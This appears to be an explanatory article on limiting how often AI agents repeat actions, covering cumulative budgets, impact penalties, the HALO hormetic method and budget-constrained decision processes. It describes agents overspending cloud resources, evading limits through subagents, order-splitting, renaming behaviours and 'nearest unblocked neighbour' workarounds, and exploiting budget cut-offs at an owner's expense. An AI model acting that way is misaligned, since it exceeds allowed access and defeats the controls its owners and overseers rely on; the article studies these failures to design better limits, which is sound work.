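# Limiting how often an AI agent repeats an action: satiation, diminishing returns and impact penalties

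## Why limiting each action does not limit the total

An AI agent is a computer system that works toward a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending messages, running code, buying things or renting computers. Many of these actions are repeatable. Most do no harm when taken once or even twenty times, but some do a great deal of harm by the ten-thousandth repetition, even though it looks just like the first. Researchers who study how to limit repetition look for rules, goals and training methods that lead an agent to act as often as its task requires and then stop.

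### What an optimising agent does

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as something that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Decision theorists make this precise with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares policies by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An optimising agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility. If a finished job has utility 100 and an unfinished one 0, a policy with a 90% chance of finishing has an expected utility of 90 and one with a 91% chance has 91, so the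 agent follows the second, whatever else differs between the two.

Developers seldom write down a utility function and instead train the agent. A person or a program scores its behaviour with a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting goal can differ from the one the developers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it cut the forest down. So a limit that developers write into the reward may be missing from the agent's goal. The mathematics fits real agents even less closely, since Tarsney concedes that treating an agent as a maximiser of expected utility is a substantive assumption. The assumption is still useful here because it makes it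 possible to work out exactly when an agent has a reason to stop.

### Twenty servers

Suppose a company gives an agent a data-processing job that needs 20 servers and lets it rent them from a cloud provider at $2 an hour each. To guard against an expensive mistake, the company uses a program that blocks any rental costing more than $5 an hour. This is a per-action limit, a test applied to each action regardless of how many came before.

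The job can run on twenty servers, which cost $40 an hour in total. The twenty-first adds $2 an hour and passes the check. So does the ten-thousandth, by which point the company is paying $20,000 an hour. If each action may cost at most L, then n actions may cost up to n × L, and the check does not limit n. Lowering L to $2 changes nothing, because each server still passes. Lowering it to $1 either blocks the job or leads the agent to rent more, smaller servers.

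Something similar happened in May 2026. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting equipment, then applied its set-up template repeatedly, duplicating all of it each time. The operator noticed a day later, when the card charge came to $6,531.30. People on the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

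Tobias Schmidt, a cloud consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive machine types, arguing that an agent that can launch only small machines can do only limited damage. That would have stopped those five machines, but it would not have limited total spending. An agent that keeps re-applying a template full of small machines passes the same check every time, and the bill keeps growing, though more slowly.

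The total can also build up across many agents, even if none of them repeats an action much. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) imagine fifty purchasing agents at one firm. Each has its own rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm is willing to have $250,000 at risk over a trading day. On an ordinary day, the agents buy independently and stay well below the firm's limit. Then a supplier's price jumps, and it makes sense for all fifty to buy at once. Every order passes its own check, but if each agent places one full-sized order, the total is $2.5 million, ten times the firm's limit.

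Small actions can also add up to harm that isn't financial. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, neither involving an attacker. In one, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network gradually takes it from the portion reserved for public safety. Each move passes the local checks, but the network still misses its required recovery time. In the other, an agent speeds up several hospital discharges, each of them justified, and together they break a rule about patients' total observation time.

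### Number, rate and total effect

A rate limit bounds how many actions may occur in a given period. Suppose the company allows ten rentals an hour. The agent can assemble its 20 servers within two hours, and running them costs $960 a day. But an agent that rents ten more at the start of every hour and returns none holds 240 servers after a day, at a total cost of $6,000. After 30 days it holds 7,200, and the total cost has passed $5 million. The number of servers grows linearly, while the total cost grows roughly with the square of the time because the company keeps paying for the old servers. A rate limit is useful because it gives people time to notice the problem, but the total it permits depends on how long they take to notice.

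Bounding the total requires a cumulative limit, which caps either the number of actions or their summed effect over a whole period. A cap on the number can still allow a large effect. For example, a cap of 25 rentals allows 25 servers, which cost $36,000 in 30 days if nobody switches them off. A cap of $2,000 on the whole job limits the spending directly and lets the agent run its 20 servers for 50 hours.

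Mohammadi and Bindschaedler argue against plain counting by comparing three things a purchasing agent might do: draft an order and cancel it, complete an order, or sign a long-term contract. These leave very different losses after every refund and cancellation. A control that counts each as one unit either allows too many contracts or, if it treats everything as a contract, blocks harmless drafts. Counting money also keeps an agent from gaining anything by splitting orders. An agent can get around a per-action limit by breaking one large order into many small ones, but the small orders add up to the same amount.

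The length of the period a limit covers also matters. A daily limit restricts short bursts of activity but still allows thirty times the daily amount over a thirty-day month, so limiting slow, sustained campaigns requires a longer period.

### Why an agent would go past twenty

This would matter little if agents stopped on their own once they had done enough. Whether they do depends on how much they value another repetition. Economists distinguish total utility, the value of everything one has, from marginal utility, the value that one more unit adds. With diminishing returns, each unit adds less than the one before. Satiation is the point beyond which more units add nothing. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an office worker for whom five paperclips is the ideal number. A sixth serves no purpose and takes up drawer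 space, so a sensible worker stops at five. But a machine that makes paperclips for the worker stops there only if its own utility function also levels off at five.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes an agent without diminishing returns. In this thought experiment, the best known in the field, programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Each paperclip is worth as much to it as the last, so it never has enough, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom deliberately chose an arbitrary goal. The machine has no malice toward anyone, and making one paperclip does almost no harm.

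Asking for a fixed number of items does not necessarily limit how much an agent does. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still spend resources on checking that there are 32 and that all meet the specification, and then on checking again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if no alternative has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check.

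The server job has the same flaw. Suppose each server independently has a 5% chance of failing during the job, and the agent's utility is 100 if at least 20 servers keep working and 0 otherwise.

| Servers rented | Chance that at least 20 work | Gain from the last server (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | – |
| 21 | 71.7% | 35.8 |
| 22 | 90.5% | 18.8 |
| 23 | 97.4% | 6.9 |
| 24 | 99.4% | 2.0 |
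| 25 | 99.9% | 0.5 |

A person would stop at 24 or 25 servers. The gain from another server shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an agent would still rent the fortieth if its utility function left out the $2 an hour the company pays for it. The same calculation that leads the agent to keep a sensible reserve also leads it to order far too many. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes this pattern in the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, where enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full.

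Servers are also useful for nearly everything else an agent might be doing, so the problem extends well beyond paperclips. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to get both, even by breaking into computers if necessary. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving so many different final goals that many different agents are likely to pursue them. An agent does not have to be greedy to seek resources.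 According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), it is enough that the agent can recognise that it will not reach its goals without them.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and the actions open to it depend on the resources it holds. Extra resources can add available actions but never remove any, so holding more cannot lower the highest utility the agent can reach, and raises it whenever the best plan needs them. Suppose the agent does not value a region's state either way, and can extract resources there and recover whatever it used in doing so, as a solar panel can generate the energy that went into making it. Extraction then leaves the agent no worse off, and it has no reason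 to leave the region alone unless its utility function gives it one. The proofs are easy, as the paper says, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent always finds the best plan.

Thorstad objects that these arguments slide from the claim that a resource would help an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it, and then to the much stronger claim that it will do so to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An artificial agent may likewise have several goals that limit one another. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever an agent's goals, but argues that without knowing those goals, one often cannot say which of the agent's options gives it more power. The idea therefore predicts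 less than its proponents hope, except where near-absolute power is within reach.

The objection is a good one against forecasts of doom, but a weaker one against the need for limits. An agent can overspend badly without any ambition to rule, as the one on DN42 did. Other values hold Thorstad back from the bank, and somebody would have to get those values into the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model allows for agents with such values. The disagreement is about how often trained agents will turn out to have them, and a company renting servers can decide it wants a limit without settling that.

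### Where a limit can go

The most obvious place to put a limit is outside the agent, in software that counts or prices its actions and refuses the next one once a fixed budget has run out. This doesn't change the agent's goals. If it had a reason to rent the twenty-sixth server before, it still has one, and now it also has a reason to look for a way around the limit.

A designer can instead change what the agent values, so that the twenty-sixth server is worth little or nothing to it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* counts a goal as bounded in this way if there is no series of policies, each using more effort than the last, that the agent would rate as fulfilling the goal better and better. The 32-paperclip goal fails this test because the agent would always rate a policy with more checking as better. The entry adds that bounding the overall goal is not enough, since a process inside the system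 may still optimize memory use, for example, as far as it can.

A designer can also leave the goal unchanged and subtract an impact penalty for changing the world more than some comparison case. The designer then does not need to foresee which action the agent will repeat, provided that the measure of change registers the harm. Alternatively, the designer can limit how hard the agent searches for the best option. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls this mild optimisation and describes an agent that, when asked to paint one car pink, does so and does not go on to cover the universe with pink cars.

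These approaches overlap. Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats both bounded goals and impact penalties as hybrids that partly restrict the system and partly give it the right aims. A company can use several of these approaches together.

### What a limit has to achieve

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) takes its standard from a problem posed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries identical is hard, so that an agent cannot pass by being too weak to cause trouble. To meet this standard in the server job, the agent must get its 20 working servers and finish, the renting must then stop, and the agent must not reach the same excess by another route.

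A limit can meet part of this and fail the rest. A cap of 15 servers stops the renting, but the job never runs. A cap of 25 allows the job and some spares, but if the company caps only the count, the agent can choose the largest machines that pass the per-action test and keep them running for months. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked neighbour. When a restriction rules out the best-scoring plan, the new best plan is often a close variant that the restriction does not cover. The better the agent is at planning, the more such variants it can find.

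Delegation is the hardest workaround to prevent. An agent that has reached its limit on renting servers can ask another agent to rent more, or create a new agent to do it. Naiff and Goel point out that some impact measures apply only to what the agent itself can do, so they may not cover the actions of a subagent that it creates and no longer controls. A simple counter that records only rentals made under the agent's own account has the same flaw, and can show 20 rentals while the company pays for 2,000.

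## Deciding what to count and where to set the limit

Before choosing a number, anyone setting a cumulative limit has to decide which actions count as the same, over what period, across which copies of the agent, and whether the need for the action comes back. If the designer chooses the wrong thing to count, a counter can work exactly as designed and still miss most of the servers a company pays for.

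### What counts as the same action

Suppose the company allows its agent 25 uses of the cloud provider's command for creating a server. The agent can still use other commands to enlarge an existing server from 4 processors to 64, or to order a database service that comes with a dozen machines of its own. It may do this without intending to evade the limit, because after the 25 uses are gone, other commands are the only way left to get more processors.

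An agent can evade a count that has a size threshold by splitting a large action into smaller ones. If the company counts only rentals above $1 an hour, the agent can rent two 90-cent machines instead of each $1.80 machine, and the count stays at zero.

Counting the effect, in processor-hours or dollars, deals with both problems, but the unit has to match the harm. Sending 10,000 unwanted emails costs very little, so the company should count messages in that case. A count can also be too broad. If it includes every command sent to the provider, the agent can use up its allowance checking whether its servers are running and never finish the job.

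### Periods, copies and returning needs

A limit's effect depends on when the count resets as well as on the length of the period. A cap of 25 rentals per calendar day allows 25 just before midnight and another 25 just after. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the rentals in the last 24 hours.

An action should stay in the count for as long as its effect lasts. A returned server stops costing money, so the company can count only the servers now running. The money already spent doesn't come back, so spending needs a separate total that never goes down. Emails need one too, because they can't be unsent.

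Separate limits for each copy of an agent fail in the same way as the separate limits on the fifty purchasing agents. The company needs one count for all the copies, perhaps with a smaller cap on each so that one runaway copy can't use up the whole allowance. An agent should also share its remaining allowance with any helpers it starts. If it has five server rentals left and starts three helpers, the four of them should share those five. If each helper got a new allowance of 25 instead, the agent could get around its limit by creating helpers.

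Some needs return with time. Henry (2025) gives the example of pizza, where each slice is worth less than the last if someone eats them all at once, but hunger has time to return if they eat one every two hours. Henry also cites a study of golfers, who value another round less soon after playing one, though its value recovers later. A lifetime cap works badly for such needs because it eventually blocks actions that have become useful again.

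The need for servers, by contrast, returns when a new job arrives. An allowance of 25 that refills every month is too large in a month with no work and may be too small in a month with three jobs. If the company can identify the event that renews the need, it should refill the allowance then and use a fixed schedule only as a fallback.

### How HALO makes repetition costly

After these decisions, the designer still has to set the limit. Henry and colleagues designed their 2024 proposal, HALO (hormetic alignment via opponent processes), to find it. The 2025 journal version calls the same method hormetic alignment. Hormesis is a pattern in which a little of something helps and a lot of it harms. In one of Henry's examples, an analysis of 12 studies linked drinking up to 600 millilitres of coffee a day to a lower risk of depression, and drinking more than that to a higher risk.

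The equations come from *Behavioral Posology* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), which models people's repeated digital behaviour as if it were a drug taken in doses. The model draws on Solomon and Corbit's opponent process theory (1974), in which a pleasant experience sets off a short good feeling and then a weaker but longer bad one. If someone repeats the experience before the bad feeling has faded, a second bad feeling adds to the first. HALO applies this model to an agent's actions and uses the predicted human mood, measured in units called hedons, as the value of repeating them.

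Each new paperclip adds one unit to a benefit store, which drains into a cost store at about 2% a minute. The cost store drains by only 0.4% a minute, so it takes almost three hours to lose half its contents, while the benefit store takes 35 minutes. If the agent makes a clip every 67 minutes, about three quarters of one clip's unit has left the benefit store when the next clip arrives, and the cost from that first clip is still rising, so the costs accumulate.

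At a steady rate of f clips a minute, the stores settle at f/0.02 and f/0.004, which means the cost store always holds five times as much. That alone would not produce a limit. If benefit and cost were simply proportional to the two stores, doubling the rate would double both, and a behaviour that was worthwhile at one rate would be worthwhile at every rate. HALO therefore converts each store into an effect with an S-shaped curve that pharmacologists use for drugs, the Hill equation. The effect is slight when the store is nearly empty, then climbs steeply, then levels off. The benefit can never exceed 1 and the cost can never exceed 3. The steady value of making clips at rate f is

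V(f) = (f/0.02)² / [1 + (f/0.02)²] − 3(f/0.004)² / [K² + (f/0.004)²]

where K is the level of the cost store at which the cost reaches half its maximum. A higher K delays the cost. With a suitable K, the benefit is larger at low rates and the cost is larger at high ones.

Henry calls the rate with the highest value the hormetic apex and the rate at which the value has fallen back to zero the hormetic limit. Both versions of the paper say that the marginal value of new clips is zero at the limit, but on their own curve the total value is zero there. Going faster starts to do more harm than good at the apex, so an agent that merely stays under the limit could leave the office barely better off than if it had no paperclips. Henry intends the agent to aim for the apex and treat the gap between the apex and the limit as a margin for error.

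### The paperclip example

The example is a small office with ten workers, and it has two versions. In the first, the workers need a steady 0.015 clips a minute, or roughly one an hour. The frequency analysis assumes that the agent keeps to a constant rate forever and uses the formula above to find the best rate and the limit. Henry reports a best rate of 0.015 clips a minute and a limit near 0.025.

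In the second form, the workers occasionally need a batch of five clips. Nothing settles to a steady level in a short burst, so the count analysis simulates batches of different sizes and adds up the benefits and costs over time. By default, the code that Henry and colleagues published with the preprint spaces the clips 50 minutes apart and follows the results for 4,000 minutes. The best batch is five clips, and the limit is near 12.

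The printed settings do not produce these results. Both versions of the paper give K as 9.2 for the frequency analysis. At 0.015 clips a minute, the benefit is then 0.36 and the cost 0.43, so the value is about −0.07, at what should be the best possible rate. For the count analysis both versions print 12.4, and putting that into the frequency formula gives a cost of 0.25 and a value of +0.11. Recomputing both analyses with both settings gives:

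| K | Best steady rate (per minute) | Rate limit (per minute) | Best batch | Batch limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 5 | 12 |
| 12.4 | 0.015 | 0.025 | none: value keeps rising | none |

The two values of K were almost certainly swapped, since switching them back reproduces all four reported results. The method is still sound, but the error matters to anyone who copies the settings. Using 9.2 for the steady supply gives a cautious limit, about a third of the intended one, but using 12.4 for batches gives no limit.

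Even with the misprint in the table corrected, the same paperclips need one K for the steady supply and another for the batches. Neither value gives both intended limits, so someone has to tell the agent which situation it is in. With K at 12.4, a clip every 50 minutes is acceptable indefinitely, and with K at 9.2, twelve clips at the same pace are too many.

The period over which the agent adds up results also matters, because benefits come early and costs late. Henry acknowledges that a short simulation therefore makes any behaviour look better than it is. With K at 9.2, a batch of twelve clips is about 90 hedons ahead ten hours after the first clip, but later costs cancel almost all of that. An agent that stopped adding after ten hours would rate twelve clips well above five.

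### Assigning limits to new behaviours

Nobody can work out curves by hand for everything an agent might do, so HALO starts with a database of seed behaviours, such as making paperclips, for which people have chosen the settings. The agent examines its surroundings, lists actions that look useful, and searches the database for similar behaviours. It gives each new action settings close to those of its matches, or asks a person if there are none. It then computes the apex and limit for each action, stores the settings, carries out the action with the best combination of the two, and starts again. Henry does not define "best combination", so it is unclear how the agent should choose between a very useful action with a low limit and a less useful one with a high limit.

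This approach depends on judging how similar behaviours are. Henry suggests using standard classification methods, but concedes that they may do badly on behaviours far from anything in the database and may fail to separate behaviours that differ almost only in context. Unfamiliar behaviours should go to a person, but Henry calls setting the threshold for that a complex challenge. Errors can also spread, because the agent stores its inferred settings alongside those people chose, and later inferences can draw on both. As a safeguard, Henry suggests starting with lower limits and raising them as trust in the system grows.

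Renaming is a bigger problem, because the algorithm passes settings from one behaviour to a similar one but not the accumulated penalty. Suppose the agent treats steel clips and brass clips as two behaviours and makes each at the best rate of 0.015 a minute. With K at 12.4, each scores +0.11. But the office receives 0.03 clips a minute in total, which is above the limit, and the true value is −0.11.

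Running copies of an agent has the same effect on a larger scale. Henry describes a limit that "any one agent" should not exceed. If ten copies each keep their own record and make clips at the best rate, each copy scores +0.11, but the value of their combined output is −1.72. The remedy in both cases is a shared cost store for everything that fills the same drawer, whatever it is called and whichever agent makes it.

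HALO handles splitting better because its full equation multiplies the rate by the size of each dose, so an agent that makes half-sized clips twice as often gets the same score. This works only if someone has measured the sizes, but the paperclip example gives every clip a size of 1.

### How much HALO settles

The example shows only that a curve of this shape exists, although Henry presents it as a solution to the paperclip maximiser. Henry chose 0.015 as the best rate by deciding what the office needed, then varied K until the curve peaked there. The limit of 0.025 follows from the other settings, and nobody measured whether that rate harms an office. *Behavioral Posology*, where the model originated, describes its parameters as "arbitrarily chosen" to resemble the way dopamine rises and clears in the brain.

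The limit is also sensitive to K. At the default K of 9, the limit is 0.0069 clips a minute. Raising K by about 2%, to 9.2, raises the limit by 27%. Below about 8.7, no steady rate of making paperclips is worthwhile under the formula. Other settings produce no limit, and Henry and colleagues warn in an appendix that a few make a behaviour look bad at moderate rates and good again at extremely high ones. They advise avoiding those settings because the paperclip maximiser could return.

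Even with the right K, the harm levels off as the rate rises. The benefit cannot exceed 1 and the cost cannot exceed 3, so the steady value approaches −2 and goes no lower. One clip a minute already scores −1.99, so going from there to a million a minute lowers the score by only about 0.01. An agent that follows the algorithm would stay near the apex, but if another part of its goal rewarded paperclips by more than two hedons, this curve would not stop it from making more.

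Human feeling is a poor measure of many kinds of harm. When an agent rents a twenty-first server, nobody feels worse until the bill arrives, long after the accumulated penalty, which halves every three hours, has faded. The penalty for past clips also fades whether or not the workers have used them. Henry agrees that pleasure is not the only thing of value and proposes adding social, economic, legal and ethical considerations. Where several emotional scores are hard to compare, the agent would obey whichever gives the lowest limit. Henry suggests replacing the invented settings with ones measured through brain scans and repeated surveys of people's moods in daily life, but notes that researchers have done little to measure how quickly emotional responses fade.

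Henry lists other weaknesses. The frequency analysis assumes a perfectly regular pace, and the count analysis covers only the first batch, though a second may begin before the negative effects of the first have worn off. Real behaviours affect one another, so designers would have to analyse many curves together. Computing the curves is slow, and a change in the environment can make the settings wrong. Henry also says that an agent that recognises the limits might start to favour short-term results, so designers should build in a priority for long-term welfare.

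None of this work tested a trained agent. Henry proposes trying the method on Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and builds up a library of repeatable skills. The closest thing to a test so far used a film recommender. *Reducing echo chamber effects* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated viewers who watched one film every 72 hours, picked at random from the system's top 20 suggestions. Each horror film added a fading penalty that pushed other horror films down the ranking. Henry and colleagues report that this reduced echo-chamber effects among the simulated viewers. This is decent evidence that a fading penalty can hold down repetition when a program applies it from outside. But the recommender only matched films by genre and average rating. It had no goal that the limit could frustrate, so it had no reason to evade the limit by, for example, relabeling a horror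 film as a thriller.

People first decide how much of a behaviour is enough. HALO then gives them a score that falls as repetitions get closer together and recovers as they spread out, and they can inspect the curve for each behaviour. Henry contrasts this with training on human feedback, which often leaves the resulting objective opaque. A company that knows it needs 20 servers for one job could simply cap the number and would gain little from such a curve. The curve is more useful for needs that return gradually, like hunger.

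Neither analysis limits how many paperclips the agent delivers over its lifetime. The agent delivers about 7,900 a year to ten people at the best rate and about 13,000 at the limit. It delivers the same number the next year, however many are still in the drawer. The batch limit doesn't cap the total either, because the agent may start another batch once the cost store has drained. An office with room for only 5,000 clips needs a separate cap on the number in stock.

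## Enforcing a fixed budget of actions

A company that sets a cap, such as 25 servers or $2,000 a job, must also decide whether the agent has to stay within it on average, in nearly every run, or in every run.

### An average budget and its price

Researchers often model a budget as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent is in some state at each step, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost to each step, for example one unit per server rented. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent's task is to

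maximise R(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget.

A designer can replace the budget with a penalty. The agent then maximises R(π) − λC(π), where λ ≥ 0, with no limit on C(π). Because expected totals are sums over steps, this is equivalent to rewarding each step with r − λc, where r is the step's original reward and c is its cost. Any ordinary training method can handle this.

Suppose the best policy at this price, π*, happens to spend exactly d. No policy within the budget can then earn more reward. Since π* has the highest value of R − λC, every other policy π satisfies

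R(π) ≤ R(π*) + λ(C(π) − d)

and the last term is zero or negative for any policy that keeps to the budget. If the agent would spend less than d anyway, the right price is zero. Designers seldom know λ in advance, so the training procedure usually raises it when the agent overspends and lowers it when the agent underspends. The agent therefore exceeds its budget during part of the training, which is fine in a simulation but not with a real credit card.

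In the server job, each percentage point of success is worth one unit. With a penalty of 1 unit per server, the agent rents 24 and stops, because the 25th would add only half a point. With a penalty of 3, it rents 23. Above about 4.2, it rents none, because even the best plan's total penalty would exceed its value.

No price makes the agent rent exactly 22 servers. If the company sets an average budget of 22, the best policy is to rent 23 servers in 22 runs out of 23 and none in the remaining run, when the job doesn't start. The job succeeds 93.2% of the time under this policy, compared with 90.5% if the agent rents 22 servers every time.

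### When a price works better than a cap

With a penalty on each action, the number of actions an agent takes depends on how useful they are. If the job becomes ten times as valuable, an agent penalized 1 unit per server rents 25 servers instead of 24. The increase is small because the gain from each extra server falls steeply.

A fixed penalty per action can't hold an agent to a chosen number of actions if each one brings the same gain. Suppose the agent can also sell computing time, and every extra server brings in 1.1 units however many it already has. If the penalty λ is 1 per server, the agent always gains by renting another, and if λ is 1.2, it never rents a server to sell time on. No value of λ makes it choose 25, and a small error in λ can turn a ban into no limit at all.

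A cap of 25 servers holds in either case, and the company doesn't have to know what a server is worth to the agent. But a cap blocks the 26th server even when the job would fail without it, and it gives the agent no reason to stop at 24 when the 25th is nearly useless. A company can use a price per server for everyday decisions and add a cap in case the price is wrong.

### On average, in most runs or in every run

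An agent can meet a limit on its average number of actions even if the number varies widely between runs. If it rents no servers in 99 runs and 2,000 in the hundredth, it averages 20. An optimising agent would choose this pattern over a steady 20 if one run with 2,000 servers brought more than a hundred times the reward of a run with 20. Because counts can't be negative, a limit of 20 does ensure that at most 1% of runs reach 2,000. That may be enough for a firm that runs thousands of jobs and cares only about its annual bill, but not if one such run can bankrupt the firm or overload someone else's network.

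A limit on the average also lets the agent ignore how much of its budget it has already used. The penalty for renting another server is the same however many it has already rented, so an agent that has rented 500 through bad luck carries on just like one that has rented five.

The company could instead limit the probability of overspending. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give the example of a research project whose managers can hire a programmer, travel or buy equipment, each with uncertain results. The managers want a strategy that keeps the project within budget with a probability of at least 0.85. The strategy with the lowest average cost may not meet this requirement. Similarly, someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

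This kind of limit ignores how far a run exceeds the budget. Suppose the company requires that at least 99% of runs use no more than 25 servers. The agent that rents 2,000 in one run out of a hundred passes, and would still pass if it rented two million. An agent that uses 20 servers in 95 runs and 30 in the other five fails, although it does far less damage. Once a run has gone over, the limit gives the agent no reason to stop renting more. Haase and Kiefer's method does not track costs above the budget, because the size of the excess doesn't affect whether the limit is met. They also point out that if only the runs that reach their goal are judged, an agent whose costs have grown too high might avoid finishing.

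Designers can account for the size of the excess by limiting the average over the worst runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk. In the uneven pattern, the worst 5% of runs average 400 servers, so limiting that average to 25 would rule out the pattern.

The strictest requirement is that the agent stays within the limit in every run. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows how to express this as a goal. If G is the total in a run and g is the limit, the agent minimises the expected excess, E[max(G − g, 0)]. This is zero only if G stays at or below g with probability one, so an agent that minimises it perfectly will always respect the limit if that is possible. Trained agents rarely do this perfectly, so companies also use a hard stop, software that refuses any action that would take the total over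 the limit.

A hard stop works reliably only if its count is accurate and up to date. If the software relies on the provider's bills and they arrive six hours late, an agent that rents 10,000 servers at $2 an hour each can spend $120,000 before the software reacts. The software should therefore add the cost of each rental to its running total before allowing the rental.

### Why the agent needs to see its count

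The agent can't plan around a total it doesn't know. A policy chooses actions according to the current state, and if the state leaves out the number of servers already rented, the agent must act the same way after three rentals as after 24. It may use all its rentals on the first of three jobs, or hold back when it has plenty left. A hard stop would still keep the total from exceeding 25, but the agent would do the jobs less well.

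Ávila Pires and colleagues solve this by adding a running total, which they call the stock, to the state. In one of their examples, the agent has to collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3 and rises by one with each apple. The agent is penalized for any distance from zero, in either direction, so it has a reason to stop when the stock reaches zero. Changing the starting stock to −2 makes the same trained agent collect two apples, without a new reward function. They also trained a single agent to reach different chosen scores in the video game Pong. So an agent can learn to aim for a set total when it can see its progress, at least where the game keeps an accurate count and the agent has no other goal.

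Keeping count makes planning harder. If the agent could be in any of ten situations and has a budget of 2,000 units, it has to distinguish up to 20,010 combinations of situation and amount spent (including zero). Each extra digit in the budget multiplies that number by about ten. Haase and Kiefer proved that, in the general case, checking whether a strategy can meet such a budget with a given probability takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A budget of 25 servers is small enough that this isn't a problem. For a $10,000 budget tracked to the cent, the designer can count in larger units and accept some rounding.

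### How a cut-off changes the agent's attitude to risk

An agent that can see its budget can also work out what happens when that budget runs out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), using survival bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In the survival version, gains add to the agent's budget, losses reduce it, and the game ends if it reaches zero. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of rounds.

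The cut-off affects its choices in two opposite ways, which both appear in the value of having a budget b at round t:

v(b, t) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) · v(b′, t + 1)

The first term is the expected reward from this round, where no loss can exceed the budget. An agent with 10 units left counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10, so gambling looks better than it should. The second term is the value of the remaining rounds, summed over each possible new budget b′ above zero. An agent that runs out forfeits this value, so it also has a reason to be careful.

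Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that the balance depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. With a large enough budget, the agent ignores the cut-off and picks whatever has the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it chooses risky options if few rounds are left and safe options if many are left, even when the safe ones give less reward.

In one example, an agent starts with $1 and flips one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, for an average of zero. Over three rounds, an agent that flips only silver ends with $4. With optimal play after the first flip, starting with gold gives an expected $6.88 and starting with silver gives $6.50. Gold comes out ahead here because a losing flip costs the agent only the $1 it has. Over ten rounds, silver is the better start because going broke on the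 first flip would forfeit the other nine rounds.

The researchers tested five language models available in 2025 on this game. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose gold when they could reason at length and silver when told to keep their reasoning short. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not as statistical evidence. The prompt also asked the models to maximise expected returns, so gold was the correct answer. The test shows that the reasoning models could find the advantage in the cut-off, but not whether an agent would exploit it at its owner's expense.

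The conflict arises when the owner bears losses beyond the agent's budget. In another example, an assistant is talking to a person who will leave if their satisfaction falls to zero. Their satisfaction is 10, and one round is left. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1, give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, or give an extremely detailed answer, which has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer is best for the person, with an expected value of 7 against 4.5 for the extreme one. But the assistant can lose only 10, so it prefers the extreme answer, which it values at 9 against 8 for the moderate one.

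Increasing the penalty for the disaster from −100 to −1,000,000 has no effect because the assistant still counts it as −10. The researchers propose rewarding safe outcomes instead. In this case, adding more than 8 to the neutral outcome makes asking for detail the best choice. Their guarantee that this works holds only if the safe and harmful actions have no outcomes in common. Otherwise, the bonus can make the harmful action more attractive too.

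Their other remedy is to have the agent plan over more rounds, so that it has more to lose by being cut off. But planning too far ahead can make an agent with a small budget overcautious. The researchers also assume in their calculations that the agent knows all the probabilities and manages only one resource.

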